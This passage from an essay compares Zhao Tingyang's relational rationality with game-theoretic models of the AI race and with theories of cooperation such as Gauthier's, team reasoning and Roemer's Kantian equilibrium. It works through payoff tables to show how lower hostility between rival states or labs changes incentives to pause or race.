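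Song also explains why many Chinese philosophers are less alarmed than Western ones about AI ending human existence. Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism don't place people above the rest of nature, and they treat change as normal. Daoist teaching includes many immortals, so a superhuman AI could be another kind of super-being. Some of these philosophers also doubt that machines will ever become more intelligent than people. Zhao is clearly an exception.

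He and Song also differ on the remedy. Song starts with self-cultivation, the traditional practice of examining and improving oneself, because she doubts that people can create moral AI without being moral themselves. Zhao considers altruism too rare to support a stable order and puts more trust in institutions. His approach has a practical advantage for rivals in a race, because each side can observe whether the other follows a rule more easily than whether it has become more compassionate.

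## How less hostility changes a model of the AI race

Zhao doesn't model the AI race, but others have since at least 2013, and many of their models include a number for how bad it would be if the rival won. Lowering that number is a fairly direct test of relational rationality, because it shows whether less hostility would change what a self-interested racer should do.

### Enmity in an early race model

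Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team that lowers its safety from 0.9 to 0.7 adds 0.2 to its score, but if it wins, the chance of disaster rises from 10% to 30%.

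Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model leaves out the possibility that some teams hate each other enough to prefer a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If one of *n* teams cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/μ. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now less safe, which costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

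*s* = μ/(*en*),

and the teams choose total safety if this comes to 1 or more. With two teams, a μ of 1 and full enmity, each team chooses a safety of 0.5, so there is a 50% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, both teams choose total safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know more. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams when μ is 1:

| What the teams know | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
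|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

Less enmity reduces the risk in every row but eliminates it only when the teams know nothing. If everyone's capability is public, the leader can see how close the next team is and cuts its safety just enough to stay ahead. Friendlier teams would therefore still take enormous risks in a close race. A leader with an advantage of 0.1 chooses a safety of 0.1 at full enmity and 0.2 at half enmity.

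The risk also depends on the number of teams. With five teams that know nothing, it is 80% at full enmity and 60% at half enmity. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, likewise find that dividing the same resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing technology, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. Some of these measures can work even if the teams dislike each other as much as ever. For example, a team that shares in its rival's discoveries loses less when the rival wins.

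### Two states and four worlds

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, apply similar ideas to two states that can either race towards superintelligence or pause. A pause is temporary, and a state that pauses may still build superintelligence first. Four variables determine what the states should do:

- **The capability gap (Δ)** is the frontrunner's lead over the laggard.
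- **The winner's advantage (W)** is how much worse it is to lose a safe race than to win it. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, so W does the same job as enmity.
- **The cost of losing control (C)** falls on both states, whoever built the AI. It can be greater than 1, so a catastrophe can be much worse than a rival's victory.
- **Technological uncertainty (σ)** makes the result harder to predict. When σ is close to 0, even a small lead almost guarantees victory.

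A state that pauses has a safety of 1, and one that races has a safety of 0.85, so there is a 15% chance of catastrophe if a racing state wins. The 15% is loosely based on surveys. Among more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, depending on the question. An earlier survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%. The authors acknowledge that such figures are very uncertain.

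If a state has safety *s* and its rival has safety *s*′, its expected payoff is

P(win) × [*s* − (1 − *s*)C] + P(lose) × [*s*′(1 − W) − (1 − *s*′)C].

Racing also increases a state's chance of winning. If two equal states have an uncertainty of 0.1, a lone racer wins about 82% of the time. Depending on the variables, the states end up in one of four "worlds":

| World | Stable outcome |
|---|---|
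| Safe Harmony | Both pause. |
| Trust | Both pause if each expects the other to, and otherwise both race. |
| Preemption | Both race, as in the prisoner's dilemma. |
| Subversion | The frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. |

Roussel and colleagues compare a W of 1 with a W of 0.7. For two equal states with an uncertainty of 0.1, their formulas give the following thresholds:

| Lowest C at which a state pauses | W = 1 | W = 0.7 |
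|---|---|---|
| If its rival pauses | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Even if its rival races | 8.9 | 5.9 |

Suppose both governments think that losing control of superintelligence would be as bad as winning would be good, so that C is 1. They race when W is 1, but when W is 0.7, each will pause if it expects the other to. The drop in W moves them from Preemption to Trust, but not to Safe Harmony, because neither will pause while the other races unless C is at least 5.9.

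Less hostility can also restrain a laggard. Suppose the frontrunner leads by 0.2, racing adds the equivalent of only 0.15 in capability, and C is 2.5. The laggard has a 12% chance of winning if both pause and a 38% chance if it races alone. At a W of 1, its payoff is 0.18 from racing alone and 0.12 from pausing, so it races while the frontrunner prefers to pause (Subversion). When W falls to 0.7, its payoff is 0.37 from racing and 0.38 from pausing, so it narrowly prefers to pause too.

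Factors other than hostility could also change these results. If W stays at 1 and uncertainty doubles to 0.2, the lowest C for a mutual pause between equals falls to about 0.76, slightly lower than with the drop in W. Roussel and colleagues put most of their hope in C rising. They cite open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes as evidence that people increasingly fear losing control of AI. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also suggests that growing risks could create the conditions for the United States and China to cooperate.

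### A smaller model worked in full

A simpler game makes it easier to see what W does. Two equal states pause or race. If either races, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe, which costs both of them C. A lone racer always wins, and otherwise each state has an even chance. As before, a safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W. The expected payoffs are:

| What happens | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Both pause | 1 − W/2 |
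| A state races alone | 0.85 − 0.15C |
| A state pauses alone | 0.85(1 − W) − 0.15C |
| Both race | 0.85(1 − W/2) − 0.15C |

Suppose C is 1 and W is 1, so that the winner takes everything.

| W = 1 | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0.50, 0.50 | −0.15, 0.70 |
| **A races** | 0.70, −0.15 | 0.275, 0.275 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Now suppose that W falls to 0.5.

| W = 0.5 | B pauses | B races |
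|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.275, 0.70 |
| **A races** | 0.70, 0.275 | 0.4875, 0.4875 |

The game has become a stag hunt. If B pauses, A gets 0.75 by pausing and 0.70 by racing, so a mutual pause is stable. Each state still chooses what is best for itself, and the game has changed only because losing is less bad.

More generally, a mutual pause is stable if 1 − W/2 is at least 0.85 − 0.15C, which means that

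W ≤ 0.3(1 + C).

When C is 1, W can't be higher than 0.6. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, derive a very similar condition. In their model, the first country to build AGI gets *A*, the second gets *B*, and both lose *c* if either hurries. A country that doesn't hurry has probability *x* of beating one that does. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*. The difference *A* − *B* corresponds to W, and if *x* is 0 and *c* is 0.15(1 + C), their condition matches the one above.

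A stable pause may still be hard to reach. At a W of 0.5, a state gains only 0.05 by pausing instead of racing if its rival pauses, but loses 0.2125 by doing so if its rival races. It should therefore pause only if it is at least 81% sure that the other will. As W falls further, it needs less confidence:

| W (with C = 1) | Confidence needed |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 81% |
| 0.4 | 63% |
| 0.2 | 30% |

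In this model, the confidence each state needs in the other depends only on the ratio of W to 1 + C, so halving W has the same effect as doubling 1 + C. Two states with a W of 1 and a C of 3 also need to be 81% sure of each other. So governments that can't become less hostile could get the same result by becoming more afraid of losing control. Reducing hostility is most useful to governments that don't take the danger of losing control very seriously, or that can't agree about it.

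W has to drop for both states, as with the shared gain in the original prisoner's dilemma. If only A's W drops to 0.5, both states still race.

### When the rival is already racing

If B races, A gets 0.425W more by racing than by pausing. This difference doesn't depend on C, because the catastrophe is equally likely and equally bad for A either way.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) bases a pessimistic theory on this cancellation. Tan describes a "suicide region" in which competitors deploy AGI although they expect a loss, because letting the rival deploy first would be worse. A more severe catastrophe makes this region larger. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that firms in a large enough market will race even when achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

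This seems to contradict Roussel and colleagues, who think a high enough C leads to a pause. But Tan assumes that the race has begun and that the rival will keep accelerating, while Abraham and colleagues consider countries that haven't yet chosen. The small model is consistent with both. Fear of catastrophe can make a state willing to join a mutual pause, but doesn't make it pause while its rival keeps racing.

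In Roussel and colleagues' model, a very high C makes a state pause against a racer, because a state that pauses still has an 18% chance of beating an equal racer, and its victory would be safe. If it races instead, it may win carelessly when it would otherwise have won safely. In the small model, by contrast, a lone pauser never wins, so it can't prevent anything by pausing.

Tan's remedies include making developers liable for disasters and sharing the winner's prize. Sharing the prize lowers W without requiring anyone to feel less hostile. In the small model, it also reduces the loss from pausing while a rival races, from 0.425 when W is 1 to 0.085 when W is 0.2, but the loss disappears only when W is 0.

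### If each racer adds its own risk

The small model assumes that the race ends when somebody wins, so two racers are no more dangerous than one. Roussel and colleagues make the same assumption and list it as a limitation, because the loser might still build its own superintelligence.

Suppose instead that each racer independently has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that neither does is 0.85 × 0.85, or 72.25%, so two racers bring a risk of 27.75%. With C and W both at 1, the payoffs are:

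| W = 1, separate risks | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0.50, 0.50 | −0.15, 0.70 |
| **A races** | 0.70, −0.15 | 0.084, 0.084 |

If B races, racing is still in A's self-interest, because A gets 0.084 from racing and −0.15 from pausing. But if A treats Zhao's relational rationality as a rule for its own choices and puts reducing harm first, it should pause, because this cuts the risk of catastrophe from 27.75% to 15% even if B races.

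A rival can also exploit the principle here. A's restraint lowers A's payoff by 0.234 and raises B's from 0.084 to 0.70. If B knows that A will pause whatever happens, B has no selfish reason to pause too, even if it bears A no malice, because it gets 0.70 from racing alone and only 0.50 from a mutual pause.

If W falls to 0.5, the conflict disappears:

| W = 0.5, separate risks | B pauses | B races |
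|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.275, 0.70 |
| **A races** | 0.70, 0.275 | 0.264, 0.264 |

Pausing is now better for A whatever B does, so A doesn't need to trust B. With separate risks, a self-interested state should pause even if its rival races, as long as W is at most about 0.26(1 + C). When C is 1, that limit is about 0.52. The game is then a stag hunt if W is between 0.52 and 0.6, and a prisoner's dilemma if W is above 0.6.

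In the stag hunt, a state that always pauses has less to fear from a self-interested rival, because a rival that is sure of the pause does better by pausing too. A rival can therefore exploit an unconditional pause mainly in the prisoner's dilemma, when W is still high. If hostility has already fallen somewhat, always pausing can remove the rival's reason to race.

The risk that a second racer adds is uncertain. If both states use similar methods, their AIs may fail for the same reasons, and the combined risk will be closer to 15%. The first superintelligence might also prevent anyone from building another. If two racers together create a 20% risk, W has to fall to about 0.22 before a self-interested state pauses while the other races. So less hostility can remove the need for trust, but only if the second racer adds substantial risk or W becomes very low.

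### If a pause means that nobody builds it

In the model so far, pausing has meant that somebody still builds superintelligence, but safely. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post, instead considers a pause in which nobody builds it and both sides get a payoff of 0. A side that builds alone then risks disaster for a chance of winning. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, building alone isn't worthwhile once the chance of disaster exceeds 10%. If disaster is only as bad as winning is good, that threshold rises to 50%.

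This threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose, because each side compares building alone with a halt in which nobody wins, and it can't lose to a rival in either case. In the small model, by contrast, a state that pauses has an even chance of eventually losing to its rival, so W makes the pause less attractive. Less hostility therefore matters more for a temporary slowdown than for a lasting ban.

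W still affects how much the two sides have to trust each other. Suppose the chance of disaster is 15% and C is 9, so building alone yields 0.85 − 1.35 = −0.5. If W is 1, a state should join the halt only if it is at least about 46% sure that its rival will too. If W is 0.5, the threshold falls to about 30%. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) also argue that superintelligence presents a "trust dilemma", or stag hunt, rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

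But less hostility could also make states more willing to race. If C is 1 and W is 0.5, a mutual race gives each side 0.4875, while a halt gives them nothing. A side that lets the other race alone still gets 0.275. Two friendly states could agree that racing is better, because each would benefit from the other's superintelligence. They might well be wrong about C, but reducing hostility won't correct that mistake. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) raises the related problem that states would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI, and that taking this into account could make racing somewhat more tempting when the risk of catastrophe is low.

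### Rivalry that a lead can't cure

Being hurt by a rival's progress doesn't always give a firm a reason to speed up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any time. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a rate β. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, below the firms' top speed of 1. If either firm's capability gets ahead of safety research, both firms are exposed to a disaster that would end all profits.

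In the simplest case, the disaster rate is the same however far ahead of safety the firms are. Two firms can then keep to the speed of safety in equilibrium if that rate is at least (1 − *g*)(α − β). With α at 2 and *g* at 0.5, raising β from 1 to 1.5 lowers the required rate from 0.5 to 0.25. So the more each firm's progress hurts the other, the easier it is for them to hold back, because if both race, each one's progress cancels more of the other's gains and they have less to gain from the risk. Racing also remains an equilibrium until the disaster rate exceeds (1 − *g*)α, or 1 in this example.

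The same two economists found nearly the opposite earlier in the year, in an example where stronger rivalry encourages a longer race. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) have firms compete for shares of a prize, and a parameter γ measures how strongly those shares depend on being ahead. With their illustrative values, firms push the technology at most about 3.5 units before stopping when γ is 1, and 1.0 when γ is 0.

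A higher γ also increases a firm's reward for its own progress, because that progress takes more of the prize from its rival. But a higher β only makes the rival's progress more harmful, and the firm can't undo that harm by going faster. For example, a state that fears Chinese or American cyberattacks has a reason to race only if more advanced AI would help it stop them. Otherwise, slowing both sides down would protect it better.

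These results depend on firms seeing each other's progress. If firms hide new AI systems until release, one can build a lead before its rival responds, which makes a joint slowdown harder to sustain in the first of the two models.

### Ill will and real vulnerability

Roussel and colleagues' W combines hostility, the benefits that spill over to the loser, and how quickly the winner gains a military advantage, and only hostility is an attitude. Their W of 0.7 illustrates the effect of a lower value and doesn't measure attitudes in Washington or Beijing.

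A slightly more detailed version separates the parts. Suppose that losing to a rival who trades with the loser and leaves it alone is worth 0.8, and losing to one who dominates it is worth 0. A thinks B would dominate with probability *d*. A also resents B's success, which costs A a further *h*. Then 1 − W is 0.8(1 − *d*) − *h*, so

W = 0.2 + 0.8*d* + *h*.

In the small model with C at 1, a mutual pause is stable for A only if A's W is at most 0.6.

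| A's situation | *d* | *h* | W | Will A join a mutual pause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fears and resents B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.88 | No |
| A stops resenting B | 0.6 | 0 | 0.68 | No |
| A also finds that it overestimated the danger | 0.4 | 0 | 0.52 | Yes, if sure enough of B |

Giving up resentment isn't enough in this example, because A must also have overestimated the chance that B would dominate. If that chance really is 60%, A's W can't safely fall below 0.68, however warmly A comes to feel about B.

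Nobody knows how large the real danger is. Rendall and colleagues mention that AI might help attackers more than defenders, for example by helping states or terrorists invent biological weapons, and a country can't protect itself from such weapons by thinking better of its rival. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that cyberattacks, or the threat of them, could stop a leading country from rushing ahead to a big advantage. They also point out that rapid AI progress increases the risk of losing control of AI, in which case no country would dominate the others. Both points suggest that racers expect too much from victory, so part of their apparent vulnerability may be a mistake that better information could correct.

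A can give up its resentment on its own, but *d* depends on what B would do with a victory. If B truly puts reducing hostility first, *d* falls, and A has less reason to race. So a change in B's outlook can lower A's W more than a change in A's own. But A has to know that B's outlook has changed, and B could get a new government before anyone builds superintelligence. A can also make itself less vulnerable to domination, even if B stays just as hostile, for example by protecting its nuclear submarines.

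## Whether individual self-interest can do the same work

The states in these race models stay selfish. When W falls, they pause because pausing now serves them better, so a clever enough egoist might not need relational rationality. Pfannkuche suspected this when he asked Zhao in Berlin what relational rationality can do that individual rationality can't.

Zhao and colleagues record that Pfannkuche cited the philosophers J. L. Mackie and David Gauthier, who hold that the best selfish policy in a prisoner's dilemma is to limit how hard you pursue your own interest, because otherwise nobody will trust you enough to cooperate. If keeping basic rules is in your interest for that reason, a society could teach its members this kind of self-interest and still hold together.

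Gauthier's proposal is one of several for getting people out of the prisoner's dilemma. Some keep the players selfish and change their circumstances, while others change how the players reason or what they want.

### Playing again

The simplest selfish reason to cooperate is that the players will meet again. Suppose A and B play the prisoner's dilemma every year, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever. A values a payoff next year at δ times the same payoff now. This discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, reflects both A's impatience and the chance that the game will stop. If A doesn't mind waiting but thinks the game has a 10% chance of ending each year, δ is 0.9.

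Cooperating forever is worth 3/(1 − δ) to A. Defecting brings 5 this year and 1 in every later year, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ,

which means that δ is at least 0.5. Two players who give next year half the weight of this one can therefore cooperate without caring about each other at all.

Permanent retaliation is harsh, because one mistake ends cooperation for good. Tit for tat, which copies whatever the other side did last, is more forgiving. But against it, A can defect once, accept a year's punishment and return to cooperation, getting 5 and 0 over two years instead of 3 and 3. This is unattractive only if δ is at least two thirds. Relational rationality would presumably favour the forgiving policy, but that policy works only if the players are more patient.

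Both policies work less well in an AI race because a successful defector may never face retaliation. Suppose a defector has a probability *w* of winning for good and then collecting 5 every year, and otherwise gets the usual permanent punishment. Cooperation then requires δ(1 − *w*) to be at least 0.5.

| Chance that defecting wins for good | Lowest δ for cooperation |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 |
| 25% | 0.67 |
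| 40% | 0.83 |
| More than 50% | None is high enough |

Patience helps less as *w* rises, because a patient racer also cares more about the years it would spend as the permanent winner.

A known last round causes a different problem. Nobody can punish a defection in that round, so both players defect in it. They then have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and so on back to the first. The economist John Roemer (2015), in *How we cooperate … perhaps*, applies this argument to fishers who agree to limit their catch. Punishing a cheat leaves the punisher worse off, so others must punish anyone who fails to do it, and still others must punish anyone who fails at that. If the number of stages is finite, nobody can punish the last group for failing to act, so they don't act, and the whole arrangement collapses. Roemer compares explaining cooperation by an infinite series of stages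 to adding epicycles to Ptolemy's astronomy.

That is a little unfair, since an uncertain ending can work as well as no ending. But many people in the AI race expect a finish line, which is part of why they race.

Even when repeated play prevents mutual defection, it can allow exploitation. If B always cooperates and A defects every second year, A averages 4 and B averages 1.5. A patient B may put up with this because refusing would leave it with 1. The folk theorem, a general result in game theory, implies that sufficiently patient players can sustain any average payoffs the game allows, provided each gets more than it would from mutual defection. Far-sighted self-interest can therefore sustain a peace in which one side exploits the other, an outcome close to Zhao's 1.8 + 0.2.

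### Becoming someone others can trust

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier tried to show that cooperation can be rational even in a single round. He compared two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser always does whatever benefits them most at the time, so they defect. A constrained maximiser cooperates with anyone they expect to cooperate and defects against everyone else. Gauthier argued that a selfish person should choose to become a constrained maximiser, because others will then cooperate with them.

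This works only if people can recognise each other's dispositions. Suppose two constrained maximisers recognise each other 90% of the time and otherwise both defect. A constrained maximiser also mistakes a straightforward one for its own kind 10% of the time and gets exploited. The average payoffs are:

| | B constrained | B straightforward |
|---|---|---|
| **A constrained** | 2.8, 2.8 | 0.9, 1.4 |
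| **A straightforward** | 1.4, 0.9 | 1, 1 |

Choosing a disposition is a stag hunt in which A needs little confidence in B. A should choose constraint if there is at least a 7% chance that B has done the same. But if constrained maximisers make the dangerous mistake 30% of the time, that threshold rises to 33%. If they make it more than 45% of the time, A does better without constraint even if B is certain to be constrained.

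The obvious objection is that people can fake a disposition to constrain themselves. As long as others reward constraint, people gain most by appearing constrained while pursuing their own interest without constraint. A lab can publish a careful safety policy that it means to drop once it is winning. Even a sincere commitment may not last, since a lab may get a new chief executive and a government may lose an election.

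Franssen's deeper objection, in *Constrained maximization reconsidered* (1994), is that Gauthier's argument applies only to a single actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers. As the table shows, if B already follows a fixed rule, A can estimate B's disposition and respond to it. If both choose strategically, as the United States and China clearly do, each may expect the other to be straightforward, and then each is right to be straightforward too.

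When parties trust each other, Gauthier's constrained maximiser does what relational rationality recommends. But it has no reason to restrain itself towards someone it expects to defect or someone too weak to offer it anything, whereas Zhao's tianxia treats nobody as an outsider.

### Asking what "we" should do

Some problems remain even when nobody wants to defect. In the game Hi-Lo, two players each choose High or Low without talking. They get 2 each if both choose High, 1 each if both choose Low, and nothing if they choose differently. Practically everyone chooses High, but standard game theory can't explain why they should. High is better for each player only if the other chooses it, so each player's reason to choose High depends on the other already having one.

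Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, show that kindness doesn't help players choose the payoff-dominant outcome. Because the players always get equal payoffs, A's payoffs stay the same however much weight A gives to B's.

In the theory of team reasoning, which Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed in different versions, players reason as a team rather than as separate individuals. Each player asks "what do we want?" and then "what should I do to play my part?" In Hi-Lo, the pair does best if both choose High, so each chooses High. In a stag hunt, each hunts the stag. In the prisoner's dilemma, if the team wants the highest total payoff, both players cooperate, because mutual cooperation yields a total of 6, a single defection yields 5, and mutual defection yields 2.

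This is probably the closest game theory comes to reasoning from the standpoint of the relationship. It also raises again the problem of what A should do when B won't cooperate.

Bacharach's team reasoner estimates the probability that the other player also reasons as a team member, then does whatever is best for the team on average. In this prisoner's dilemma, it cooperates even if that probability is zero, because the pair's total payoff is still 5 instead of 2. The team reasoner gets nothing but has made no mistake by the team's standard. Relational rationality leads to the same choice if it is a rule for one agent's choices.

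Sugden finds this unacceptable. He thinks team reasoning must give each player more than they could guarantee alone, which here is a payoff of 1. He also thinks no player has to cooperate without some assurance that the others will. His version comes closer to Confucian improvement because everyone has to benefit, but it leaves A waiting for assurance that B will cooperate.

In the small model of the AI race, with C and W both at 1, Bacharach's version oddly gives A no basis for choosing between pausing and racing if B is already racing and a second racer adds no danger. The two states' payoffs add up to 0.55 either way, because A's decision affects only who is likely to win, which doesn't change the total. If A's racing adds a separate 15% risk of catastrophe, it cuts the total to about 0.17. A team reasoner would then pause, as would someone following a rule of reducing harm, and for much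 the same reason.

Team reasoning by itself doesn't determine which team a racer should join, whereas Zhao holds that the team includes everyone. American labs could reason as a team with Washington and race against China more efficiently. Roemer describes Stone Age New Guinea, where cooperation flourished inside thousands of tribes that fought one another, and young men cooperated in making war.

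Neither Bacharach nor Sugden, who developed the theory of team reasoning, holds that reason requires people to identify with a group. For Bacharach, identification is a psychological process that people don't choose rationally, while Sugden thinks they can choose it. The philosopher Susan Hurley disagreed, arguing that a theory of rational choice should specify which unit ought to act. Gold and Colman see large and probably insuperable problems with showing that it is irrational not to identify with a group, which is in effect what Zhao's ontology of coexistence tries to show. They think an argument from morality is more promising.

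Zhao's principle has one practical advantage over team reasoning. A team needs a shared objective, and Washington and Beijing don't have one for the future of AI. They could still try to do each other less harm, although they would have to agree on what counts as harm.

### Doing what you would like everyone to do

Roemer leaves people's preferences selfish but changes how they choose. An ordinary player takes everyone else's behaviour as fixed and looks for the best response. Roemer's "Kantian" player instead takes the action they would most like everyone to take.

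In a game where the players are in identical positions, write V(*s*, *s*) for each player's payoff when everyone plays strategy *s*. Then *s* is a simple Kantian equilibrium if, for every other strategy *t*,

V(*s*, *s*) ≥ V(*t*, *t*).

This gives Zhao's universal imitation test an exact form, and in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma it again favours cooperation.

This kind of cooperation doesn't require altruism. In Roemer's example, I hunt deer with you because the deer will feed me, and I don't need to care whether it feeds you. He also proves that, in the economies he models, making people more altruistic doesn't change the Kantian equilibria. That should encourage Zhao, who thinks altruism is too rare to build a society on.

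Kantian players may still choose hostility, however. Let the payoff for defecting against a cooperator rise from 5 to 8. If both players cooperate with the same probability *p*, each expects

3*p*² + 8*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)² = 1 + 6*p* − 4*p*².

Each player's expected payoff is highest when *p* is 0.75, at 3.25 compared with 3 for certain cooperation. So each player defects a quarter of the time, and at least one defects in about 44% of games. Roemer derives the general version of this result and accepts that Kantian cooperation can fall short of what most people would call ideal. Each player risks being exploited for a chance to exploit the other. Someone who puts reducing hostility first would refuse that gamble, even though both players expect to gain from it. This difference is serious if the prize for winning an AI race is large enough.

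Another difficulty is that my choice doesn't cause yours. Gold and Colman describe a related theory in which people expect others to act as they do, and so treat their own cooperation as a sign that others will cooperate. Most decision theorists think this confuses correlation with causation. A Kantian needn't make this mistake, but still gets 0 when cooperating with an ordinary selfish player.

Roemer accepts that few people are Kantian regardless of what others do. He believes many are conditional Kantians, who need to see that they face the same situation as the others and to trust that enough of them will reason the same way. He calls people who go first without that trust "saints".

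One lab that slows down without waiting for others can make a great difference. Suppose five labs would slow down once 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 others, respectively, had done so. The first slows down, which leads the second to follow, and eventually all five slow down. If the first lab instead waits for one other, none of them slows down, although the labs are nearly as willing as before. The labs that endorsed a slower pace within hours of one another in September could be waiting for one another in this way.

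Some experimental evidence supports the idea. In a trust game, the first player can send money to the second, the experimenter multiplies it, and the second can return any amount. A selfish second player returns nothing, so a selfish first player sends nothing. Roemer reports that in 34 games among students, 11 first players sent everything, and 9 of them got at least their original stake back. Only 4 pairs played the selfish equilibrium. He interprets the 11 as Kantians who trusted their partners. This fits the results, but generosity would also explain their choice, and only 3 of their partners returned the full Kantian amount. We can also infer little about governments that fear domination from students playing for small sums.

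### When the players are unequal

"Do the same as me" is a clear rule for identical players but not for a leading lab and a smaller rival. Roemer's main solution is to have players consider proportional changes. In a multiplicative Kantian equilibrium, nobody would want everyone to scale their efforts up or down by the same factor.

Grillo (2026) shows how this can hurt the weaker party in *Cooperation via Universalization in Asymmetric Social Dilemmas*. His example adapts easily to two labs that fund shared safety research. The smaller lab has a budget of 1 and the larger has 3. Each lab's payoff is the total both labs spend on shared research multiplied by the amount that lab keeps for itself.

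| Rule | Smaller lab gives | Larger lab gives | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each does what is best for itself | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5, 2.25 |
| Both give the same share (Kantian) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1, 3 |
| Both keep the same amount | 0 | 2 | 2, 2 |
| Both gain equally | 0.1875 | 1.8125 | 1.625, 2.375 |

The smaller lab would be better off if both labs were selfish than if both gave equal shares. Sloev and Lianos (2026), in *Three Barriers to Kantian Cooperation under Inequality*, find that in this kind of game the poorer side gains from equal shares only if the richer side has less than 1.25 times as much. They also consider an equally Kantian rule, that both sides keep the same amount. With these budgets, that rule leaves the larger lab worse off than selfishness would. Each lab can therefore invoke equal treatment to demand a different agreement.

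The last row shows Grillo's own proposal, which counts two contributions as alike if they give both sides the same gain over the selfish outcome. The players then choose the largest equal gain available, here 0.125 each. This is very close to Confucian improvement and better in one respect, because it also limits how unequal the gains can be. However, the two sides need a common measure of their gains and must accept the selfish outcome as a fair starting point, so a lab that is ahead because it cut corners on safety would keep that advantage.

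### Disliking unequal results

Behavioural economists often explain cooperation by changing their assumptions about what people want. In a well-known model by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt (1999), people dislike inequality. A player loses α units of utility for each point they are behind the other player and β for each point they are ahead.

Defecting against a cooperator then brings 5 − 5β, so a player with a β above 0.4 prefers to cooperate and get 3. Against a defector, cooperating brings −5α and defecting still brings 1. If both players have a β above 0.4, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt, just as it did when both placed more value on cooperating, and they still need to trust each other.

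Dislike of inequality can also lead to harm. Suppose a leader has 14 and a follower has 10, and the follower can sabotage the leader in a way that leaves both with 9. A follower with an α above 0.25 will do it, losing 1 so that the leader loses 5. Relational rationality forbids such an attack, and Zhao, who is relaxed about inequality, wouldn't share the motive.

Roemer objects to explaining cooperation by adding a taste for fairness to the payoffs. He accepts that people resent cheats and feel a warm glow when they cooperate, but thinks these feelings are by-products of a belief about what everyone should do. On his view, people resent a cheat because the cheat isn't doing it. If he is right, adding the taste to the payoffs describes cooperation but doesn't explain why people cooperate.

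Altruism and Kantian reasoning often lead to the same outcome. In a Berge equilibrium, each player's payoff is as high as the others' choices can make it, so the players look after one another's interests. *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* (2026) cites a finding that in symmetric games the efficient Berge equilibria are, with rare exceptions, also Kantian equilibria. When equals cooperate, their behaviour therefore may not reveal whether they are acting from altruism or asking what they would like everyone to do.

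### Zhao's reply to Pfannkuche

Zhao didn't go through these theories in Berlin. He made three claims for relational rationality besides his sum of 1 + 1 = 3, and Zhao and colleagues record them.

Zhao says the greatest advantage of relational rationality is that it rules out war and conflict, and so the worst outcomes. A player who always cooperates prevents mutual defection, but a selfish opponent can still take everything, which Zhao also wants to exclude. Both players have to be relationally rational to avoid both bad results. Two patient, self-interested players can also avoid mutual defection, so this advantage is smaller than Zhao suggests.

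He also claimed that full trust removes almost all the effort of dealing with each other. This counts somewhat against Pfannkuche. If B keeps its word only while doing so benefits it, A has to keep checking whether it still does. If B puts avoiding harm first, whatever it stands to lose, A can check less often. But A has to know that B is like this, which is just as hard here as it was for Gauthier, and checking less often makes it easier for B to fake it. *Evolutionary stability of Kantian optimization* similarly finds that Kantian players do better than selfish ones only if they can identify whom they are playing against. Otherwise, natural selection favours the selfish players.

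The last claim, that good relationships create gains beyond what a fair division would give each side, is the most interesting for AI labs. A lab that finds a dangerous flaw in a rival's model would have trouble selling the warning, because the rival can't judge its worth before hearing it and has no need to pay afterward. A custom of giving such warnings freely, as Zhao's villagers help with the harvest, avoids this problem. Bargaining over each warning would probably lose some of the gain.

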